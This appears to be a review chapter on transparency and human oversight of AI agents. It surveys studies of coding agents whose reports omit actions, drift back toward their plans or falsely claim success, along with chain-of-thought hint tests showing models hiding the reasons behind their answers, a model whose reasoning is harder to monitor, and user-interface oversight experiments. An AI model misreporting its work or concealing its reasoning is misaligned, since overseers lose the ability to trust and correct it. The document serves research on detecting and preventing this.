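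Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit a program and run the tests. Instead, it reads the file, runs the tests, and then edits the program twice, but its report lists the steps in the order it had planned.

| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, run |
| Log | read, run, write, write |
| Report | read, write, run |

The plan and the log share two steps in the same order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The report's match is 3/3 with the plan and 2/3 with the log, so the repair index is +1/3. Three of the four logged actions have a matching claim, so omission is 1/4.

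Someone reading this report would assume that the tests checked the finished program, but they ran before either edit. Each claim is true by itself, and the omission score is low.

### What the reports leave out

Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, so the average report referred to about one logged action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report without its log and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored these lists against the logs with the F1 measure, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of logged actions the list includes. The average score was 0.202 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

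Both results depend heavily on the length of the report relative to the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions has an omission score of at least 0.93. "Renamed the function in all 12 files" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven. The second test has a similar limit, because a list of four correct actions gets an F1 score of only about 0.13 against a log of 59. The researchers rejected another formula for the repair index because of this limit, but kept F1 for this test.

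The numbers therefore mainly reflect how short the reports are. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so it was also a weak predictor of those changes.

A summary can leave out most of an agent's actions. A report that listed every file the agent opened would take about as long to read as the log, and the reader presumably delegated the work to save time. But an omission can reasonably be judged harmful if the missing fact would have changed what the reader did next and nothing else in the report would lead her to look for it. Omitting thirty file reads is usually harmless, but it is harmful to omit that the tests ran before the last edit or that the agent deleted a folder.

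By this test, a few actions matter far more than the rest. Only 1,148 of the logged actions, or 0.3%, were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not calculate what share of these commands appeared in reports, which would be more informative about harm than the overall omission rate.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, came closer to measuring harmful omission. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files with planted defects and to report how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it reached the model, yet agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the agents' reports with the list of files they had covered.

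| What the agent reported about the missing files | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that the review was incomplete | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% | 58.2% |

When agents covered every file, they missed 32.4% of the defects. The rows are only roughly comparable because they had different mixes of tasks, and some tasks had harder defects than others.

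Agents that disclosed that they had left some files unchecked missed the most defects, but their users knew to keep looking. Users of the agents that said nothing were worse informed, even though those agents did better work. This omission is clearly harmful, since the user had asked about the scope and could have had the remaining files checked.

The models misled users in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files out of a review, it claimed the review was complete 59% of the time and disclosed the omission the rest of the time. Grok 4.6 claimed completeness in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but failed to mention the omission in 66%. A user who has learned to doubt Claude's claims of completeness could easily overlook files that Grok skipped without saying so.

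These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and they made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, average divergence was 0.36, and agents skipped about 28% of the planned steps. Divergence had no detectable connection with whether developers later changed the code. Dropping a planned step after reading the files may often be sensible.

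The reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair index was zero, and the index was positive in 39% of sessions. But it tended to be higher when execution departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan. They don't claim to know why, but the model may base its summary on the plan, or its training may favour a coherent story.

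Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the repair index cannot exceed zero. More generally, the index cannot exceed divergence × |P|/|R|. The settings-file example reaches this limit (1/3 × 3/3 = 1/3). Because the limit rises with divergence, some correlation would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports.

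Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result and doesn't remove the limit. The researchers could measure how much of the correlation the limit explains by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and recalculating. Any correlation that remained could not come from agents following their own plans.

The index also treats the order of claims in a report as a claim about the order of events. People often describe their most important work first, and an agent may do the same. For these reasons, the finding is better evidence that readers shouldn't infer the sequence of events from a report than that agents systematically misrepresent what happened.

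### How often reports are false

The study can't establish how often agents make false statements about their work. The researchers classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported by the log, using a language model to decide where fixed rules couldn't. They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model had accepted 67% of these claims as supported, while the researchers accepted only 36%.

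Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3%, though they call it a lower bound because the model mostly erred in the agent's favour. Ninety-nine claims are too few to safely support even that, particularly as the researchers chose them to cover each kind of verdict. The hand-coded cases are still useful as illustrations. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

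Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, approached the problem through developers' complaints. They searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent, typically a premature claim of success. (This is a share of the episodes, so it doesn't mean that 22.58% of sessions had a false report.)

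In one case, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

The rate of misalignment of all kinds fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of what remained. Tang and colleagues plausibly suggest that training may reward correct code and completion more readily than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. However, the rise was not statistically significant when they looked at code-editor and command-line agents separately. A shift toward command-line use could explain part of it, because command-line sessions became more frequent over the period and inaccurate reports were more common among command-line episodes (26.66%) than code-editor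 episodes (20.36%).

Complaints are also a poor way to find the most harmful reports, because developers can't object to false claims they haven't noticed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by sampling reports from SWE-chat whether or not anyone had objected. One researcher compared each report with the session's records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that contradicted the records or went beyond what they established.

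The 37.24% figure doesn't confirm the earlier 35.3%, because it is a share of reports and the earlier figure is a share of claims. Even a long report counts among the 162 if it has one overstatement, and 62 of them had just one. Yang and colleagues also caution that 37.24% describes their sample and isn't an estimate for the whole collection.

They separately classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. More than two thirds (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check result it relied on was from the previous version. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

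Yang and colleagues suggest that the second agent could have written that the plug-in had started with the stand-in, but that nobody had yet checked it in the real program. This would take only two sentences, so brevity is a weak excuse for this kind of misleading omission.

The log may not show whether an agent's report is accurate if the agent has filtered what the log records. In another of their cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". One of these lines showed that the checker had gone through 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported that everything was clean, but the checker prints the same line when it has found errors, and a later run found one.

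Agents' reports of failure seem to be more dependable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial completion. The sample is small, but it supports spending the available checking time on claims of success.

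Another language model can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the session's records. It found 87% of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, while the same model found 60% when they simply asked it to look for them. This is much more encouraging than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's failed check, which used an older, smaller model. But the detector may share some of the researchers' errors, and nobody has tested whether its warnings help developers make better decisions.

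All three studies of real sessions draw on SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their conceded claims from Tang and colleagues' list of episodes, so the three studies are not fully independent evidence. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish them, and may not represent work inside companies.

### Testing whether a model states its real reasons

Even an accurate list of an agent's actions wouldn't tell an operator why the agent chose them. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, but this text may not faithfully describe how they reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers can't easily inspect the process that produced an answer, so they look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

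The commonest test plants a hint and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model changes its answer to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

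Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and acknowledges the hint on 20 of them. Its score is 20/50, or 40%. Questions on which the hint had no effect don't count, because there was no influence to report.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen's team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of honesty. The team also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

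Young repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and bigger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

The results differ widely between kinds of hint, and the average also depends on the scoring method. Young's main scorer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to three other models.

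| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

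The gap is especially large for the professor's opinion. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that they had not presented the opinion as a reason for their answer. A mention is enough for a reader who only wants to know that there was a hint, but not for one who wants to know the reason for the answer.

Because scoring can vary this much, the figures from 2025 and 2026 don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first study and 74.8% in the second. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

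The test has other weaknesses. An unsure model may switch to the hinted answer by chance, and would then be right not to mention the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and by leaving them open-ended so that a random guess is unlikely to match the hint. Exam questions are also very different from the work of an agent that edits files for an hour.

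*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how training can lead a model to act on reasons it does not state. A model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it follow wrong hints increasingly often, but it seldom mentioned them. The hints were correct often enough that the model could earn reward by following them without mentioning them.

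By a rough keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that they suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the instructions asked them to select one answer, which gave them little reason to explain it. In either case, users who see only the answer miss most of the acknowledgements, and users of coding agents may be in this position. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found separate reasoning text in only 670 of the 5,851 sessions they studied. Its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it was a summary.

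Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people detect bad behaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation. If an agent writes that it is going to skip the tests, the operator has good reason to check whether it did. But she can't conclude that nothing went wrong just because the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

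OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI also found that Astra was better able to control what it wrote in its reasoning.

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in seemingly unrelated text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also decreased on OpenAI's standard evaluations, not only in tests that encourage evasion. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra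 model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for less informative reasoning. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and its reasoning reveals this in 90 of them, while a newer model misbehaves in only 50 of 10,000 but its reasoning reveals 30. Someone who relies on the reasoning would miss 10 cases with the older model and 20 with the newer one, even though the newer one misbehaves half as often. These numbers are invented, and Astra's better behaviour may or may not outweigh its less informative reasoning.

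A fall in detected misbehaviour is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, some of the fall could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour.

Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more computation without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts worried mainly that other companies would take the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard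 for monitorability.

OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Activation displays are one possibility, if OpenAI provides them. Users can already check the agent's claims against the log and the finished work without trusting its stated reasons.

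## How people oversee language-model agents in practice

Several recent studies examine whether users check an agent's work, and whether a better interface helps them do so. Most cover coding agents or computer-use agents, which operate a web browser by clicking, scrolling and typing.

### What the user sees

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research interface for a computer-use agent. Suppose a user asks it how much her family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. She sees:

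- a plan, which she can edit before the agent starts
- a trace that describes each action as the agent takes it, with summaries of groups of actions
- a live view of the browser, which she can take over at any point
- screenshots, which she can open from the matching action in the trace
- a request for approval before any action that the agent can't reverse, such as a payment
- a final answer with a summary of how the agent reached it

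She can also run several tasks at once, so she may be looking elsewhere for most of the time.

Similar features are common in other products. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists plan previews, confirmation of risky steps, takeover by the user and explanations of actions among the most practical ways to oversee agents. It also recommends favoring actions that the user can undo, such as saving a draft.

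### Errors that users missed

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting a website's tuna appetizer recipes in a file, and calculating how much two adults and two children would save over four visits to an aquarium.

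Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza order, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium sum. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

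Some of the ten wrong answers came from the difficulty of correcting the agent rather than from unnoticed errors, since the participants who spotted the estimated price still didn't get the right answer. One participant also noticed that a recipe was missing but decided that five out of six was good enough. The researchers did not count this among the five wrong results.

Other users didn't use the evidence in front of them. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace's report that the agent had added three items to the cart, though the cart in the browser held only two. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Many found the trace too long and repetitive to go back through.

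### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph whose underlined phrases opened the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington.

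Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
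| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants made the most correct judgements with the specification, but they took about a third longer with it. The comparison is weak because the lead was only six judgements out of 23, and because each design came with its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones.

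On average, participants ranked the original Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference. But the eight who also ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put the trace first, because of its detail.

### Why a reasonable process is convincing

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think displays that emphasise the overall process encourage this mistake, and the flowchart's low score fits their view.

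The aquarium task shows how an agent can follow reasonable steps and still get the wrong answer. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and annual passes for the family cost $290. Four visits would cost $440, so the passes save $150. An agent that guesses $20 for the child's ticket will report a saving of $110. It still visited the website, looked up prices, multiplied by four and subtracted the cost of the passes, as a careful person would. A flowchart of these steps looks the same whether the child's price came from the website or from a guess.

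A sensible process is therefore weak evidence if agents that get the answer wrong usually follow one too. Say that an agent is right 60% of the time, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of those with wrong ones. Then a user who sees a reasonable process should raise her estimate that the answer is right from 60% to only 63%, because 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.34) = 0.63. (These numbers are invented.)

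An unreasonable process is much more informative. In this example, seeing one should lower her estimate from 60% to 33%. Participants did find errors this way. One noticed that the agent was supposed to rely on reviews by parents but had never checked whether the reviewers had children. So hiding the process altogether would be a mistake. People who used the specification also complained about losing the context, and they went back to the full trace more often than those who used the other two designs.

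### A faster interface and misplaced confidence

For their last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't tell, or a red cross if the agent had found that the answer contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a static copy of the original. Half the answers were wrong.

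The researchers published averages for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong judgement. The counts in the table follow from those averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when the user caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
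| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. When users caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The spread was about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67, and the correction reduces this to 0.65. The reported value is −0.65 because the time went down.

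This is the study's most favourable result, and it covers only the trials in which the user found the error. Across all trials, the saving was 12 seconds (g = −0.29). Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and the gain came entirely from people accepting two more right answers, since they caught the same number of errors as before.

More worryingly, the new interface made people much more confident when they missed an error (g = 0.85). With the original interface, people who had wrongly accepted an answer were much less sure of themselves than people who had rightly accepted one, so users could have caught some of the errors they missed by rechecking answers they felt unsure about. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both cases.

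The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers made the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent falsely reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as whether a screenshot matched the text or arithmetic like the multiplication in the aquarium example, and missed errors elsewhere.

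A more charitable explanation for the lack of improvement is that participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which would have made the two interfaces perform alike. Several said they wouldn't take this much trouble in everyday life. A better display might therefore help a hurried user more than it helped these participants, though the ticks might also mislead her more.

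A study of 12 people can't settle the matter. If we treat the 24 judgements of wrong answers per interface as independent, the result is compatible with people catching as many as 28 percentage points more errors with the new interface than with the old one, or 28 points fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. The study can establish that a certain kind of mistake happens and how the people who make it justify it, and their written explanations are more useful for this than the averages.

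### Bringing the user in at the right time

In that study, people looked at the answers only after they were finished. Users can also intervene earlier, but every check takes time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, where the aim is to finish the task in the least time. Confirming every step is tedious, but if users check only at the end, one early error can force them to start again.

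A simple calculation, which is not their model, shows the trade-off. An agent has to carry out 20 one-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of going wrong. A check also takes a minute, and if it reveals an error, the agent repeats everything since the last check. If the user checks after every k steps, each stretch of k steps takes (k + 1) / 0.95^k minutes on average, including checks and repeats.

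| User checks | Expected total time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 42 minutes |
| After every 5 steps | 31 minutes |
| Only at the end | 59 minutes |

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals the error. Users of Magentic-UI missed nearly half the wrong answers, so when a user checks may matter less than whether they can see what is wrong.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct those actions once they were visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under strategies built around a plan, but users weren't correspondingly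 better at stopping the ones that remained.

Suppose that agents take 40 problematic actions under one strategy and 20 under another, and that users stop a quarter of them in both cases. The number that get through falls from 30 to 15. The second strategy is safer, but the people using it are no better at supervising a running agent. An organisation that relied on them to catch the remaining 20 problematic actions would find that they stopped only five.

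Plans have an advantage because the user reads them before the agent acts and knows that it is waiting for her decision. Once the agent is running, she has to notice for herself when a click needs her judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that intervention depended partly on whether users could recognise risky moments, and not only on which controls they had. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The strategies differed most clearly in users' trust, and those differences depended on the context.

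*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested live supervision where the risky moments were deliberately hard to recognise. Dark patterns are website designs that manipulate people, for instance by ticking a box in advance. In one case, an agent running on GPT-4o consented to personalised advertising because a misleading question made this look like a condition of subscribing. Agents avoided more dark patterns when people watched and could stop or override them than when they worked alone. But the supervisors' attention narrowed, their mental load rose, and some of the manipulation still worked. The agents in this study are now old, so the figures for how often they fell for dark patterns are probably out of date, but the supervisors' difficulties depend less on the model.

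### What developers say they do

Professional developers have more freedom than experimental participants to decide how to supervise an agent. For Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. They found at least four forms of oversight:

- control set in advance, when the developer configures the agent before giving it a task
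- joint planning, when developer and agent work out the approach together
- live monitoring, when the developer watches the agent work
- later review, when the developer examines the finished code

Earlier research concentrated on live monitoring and later review, but the interviews show that developers also try to prevent errors before the agent starts. This seems wise, since plans reduced problematic actions in the experiment with 48 people. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers in Dhanorkar's study did little live monitoring and relied more on later review.

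Reviewing code that someone else has written is hard, and the developers used shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two of them from the same interviews. Some developers treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and some assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time, but both can fail without any visible sign. Coding agents often depart from their plans, as the previous section showed. Tests catch only the faults they were written to check for, and the agent may have written the tests itself.

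Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is defensible, since a developer who checked every line as carefully as if she had written it might save no time by using an agent. But it becomes a problem when how closely she checks doesn't depend on the risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a separate interview study about permission requests, software practitioners reported adjusting how closely they looked to the task's risk and complexity, but also to how much they trusted the agent and how little time they had. They tended to step back as their confidence grew, which is reasonable if the agent has proved reliable. Time pressure is a worse reason to check less, because it has no bearing on the agent's reliability.

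The same pressures affect approval requests. Users who have to approve many routine actions in a row stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". They also argue that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. Their remedies include interfaces that deliberately slow the user down at important moments, and staff rotas that give overseers a rest. Much of their evidence comes from older automation or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so the claim about agents is a plausible extension of Bainbridge's argument, but nobody has tested it properly yet. Slowing users down also takes up some of the time they hoped to save by delegating.

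Interviews with a small sample can reveal which practices exist, but not how common they are. If one developer in five uses a certain shortcut, a random sample of 17 has a 98% chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.8^17). But if three of the 17 mention it, the true share could plausibly be from about 4% to 43%. The 17 developers interviewed were also far from a random sample. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and developers elsewhere were often unwilling to talk about confidential work.

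Interviews also can't establish whether a practice works. A developer who trusts passing tests will remember the bugs the tests caught, but she may never learn about the ones they missed. She may also misreport how much attention she paid. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which people readily described checking less when they programmed with AI. To test this, the paper describes a controlled study that records participants' gaze and actions as well as their own accounts. The study includes silent failures, which users discover only if they decide to look, and visible ones, which show them that something needs their judgement.

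### What builders mean by transparency

People who build agents disagree about what the agents should show. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task and exchange messages. Eight had technical jobs, and five were in roles such as design or product management.

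For some participants, transparency meant telling users what the system can't do. One observed that companies publish long lists of a product's abilities, but "very rarely do you see, like, here's all the things that it can't do". Others wanted developers to be able to see the system's inner workings to find bugs. One thought it was still too early to give users in general this kind of visibility. Another suggested that developers need full detail but a summary serves users better, and a third wanted logs that would let both groups follow the agents' messages step by step.

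Lists of limitations, complete logs and summaries address different problems. A list of limitations helps someone decide whether to use the system, but it won't show that the agent guessed a ticket price this afternoon. A complete log contains the guess, but probably nobody will read far enough to find it. A summary is short enough to read, but its author, which may be another agent, decides whether to mention the guess. A company's builders can therefore sincerely call a system transparent even when it doesn't give operators the information they need.

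Naik and colleagues treat the different meanings as complementary and argue that designers should adapt transparency to its audience, much as the IEEE standard does. All 13 builders in their study worked for one company, so it shows that builders hold these views but not which view is most common in the industry. Passi and Vorvoreanu worked on both this study and the developer interviews, so the two aren't independent.

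### Reviewing a finished task as a diagram

If developers mostly review an agent's work after it has finished, a better record of that work could help them. Wu and colleagues built Trace2Flow, which turns the trace of a completed task into a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file or classifying a message, and the arrows show how data moves between operations. Users can edit the diagram and run it again.

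The researchers based the design on 10,803 public templates from n8n, a service for automating office work, and on a survey of people who use agents or automation tools. They then asked 20 regular users of agents to review completed tasks that contained errors, some made by the agent and others already present in the user's original request.

Participants understood the work better and found more errors with the diagram than with prompt-based interaction alone. Some of the errors were difficult or impossible to see in the final output. For example, an agent that ranks job applicants might read only PDF files. The ranking may look sensible even though it omits three people who sent their CVs in another format. A box labelled "select PDF files" in the diagram gives the reviewer a chance to notice the problem.

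This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Microsoft study, in which the flowchart did worst, because Wu and colleagues compared a diagram with no diagram, while the Microsoft researchers compared a flowchart with two other summaries. The kind of error probably matters too. A diagram can reveal a missing or badly chosen step, like the one that excluded some of the CVs, but it's much less useful when the agent took the right step and got the wrong number from it. Testing both kinds of error with both designs would show whether this explanation is right.

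Participants' checks succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, such as the diagram and the output. This fits the aquarium and pizza cases, where the trace alone was misleading. The finding doesn't prove that telling people to cross-check would help, because those who cross-checked may already have been more careful.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which analyses users' own accounts of failed delegation, recommends making such comparisons easier by arranging the agent's actions by goal instead of by time, and by showing screenshots or short video replays as evidence of what happened. A replay of the pizza order would have shown two items in the cart regardless of what the trace reported, but someone would still have had to watch it.

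Trace2Flow gives users another reason to review its diagram, because they can reuse it for the next similar task. In the study, people who adapted the old diagram and people who adapted their old prompt did not differ significantly in success, time or difficulty. Participants tended to prefer the diagram when they had used automation tools before and only needed to make a small change. Reuse makes careful review more worthwhile because the reviewer benefits more than once, but any error she misses will also be in the next run.

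## What reviews and meta-analyses find across the studies

Results from experiments on transparency conflict often enough that someone could pick a few studies to support almost any conclusion. In a systematic review, reviewers guard against this by setting their search terms and criteria in advance and including every study that qualifies. If the studies report enough data, the reviewers can also do a meta-analysis, which combines the results into an average effect.

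### Seventeen papers on safety-critical work

Many of the experiments described so far appear in the systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues. They searched three databases for papers from 2000 to January 2021 whose keywords mentioned automation, transparency and an effect on operators. The search returned 1,714 records, including 139 duplicates. They narrowed these to 59 papers by reading titles and abstracts, then to 17 by reading the full texts.

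To qualify, a paper had to report an experiment that compared more and less transparent versions of a system in a safety-critical setting. It also had to measure situation awareness, workload or performance, so papers that measured only trust didn't qualify. Nine of the 17 qualifying papers studied military systems. The oldest dates from 2014, 25 years after Norman's paper on missing feedback.

The reviewers sorted the papers by what participants had to do.

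| Participants' task | Papers | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Measured in one paper, with conflicting results | No change | Better decisions in three papers, no effect in one; response times mixed |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one paper | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment |
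| Monitor only | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured; no effect where it was |

The reviewers conclude that transparency looks promising for the first two tasks and doesn't add to workload. This is reasonable for proposals, although in one 2021 experiment people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another proposal experiment, airline pilots checked an agent's suggested landing sites less when the agent was more transparent. They may have had less left to check, or they may have become less careful.

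The evidence for supervision is weaker than the table suggests because the favourable results come from two research teams, one working with nuclear operators and the other with drones that requested specific help. The evidence on monitoring supports few conclusions because only one of the six papers measured performance.

Van de Merwe and colleagues warn that the quality of the studies varied. Twelve of the 17 used non-experts, typically students or local people. Four used experts, but in two of these the experts were ordinary drivers watching a self-driving car. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Only five papers measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, which matters because a display can improve one while making another worse.

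Different measures of situation awareness can give different results. In an experiment on planning missions for a helicopter and its accompanying drones, transparency improved situation awareness as measured by SAGAT's questions but not by participants' own ratings on SART. The reviewers suggest that SART may mostly measure people's confidence in their own awareness. If the experimenters had used only SART, the review's table would have listed the study as finding no improvement in situation awareness.

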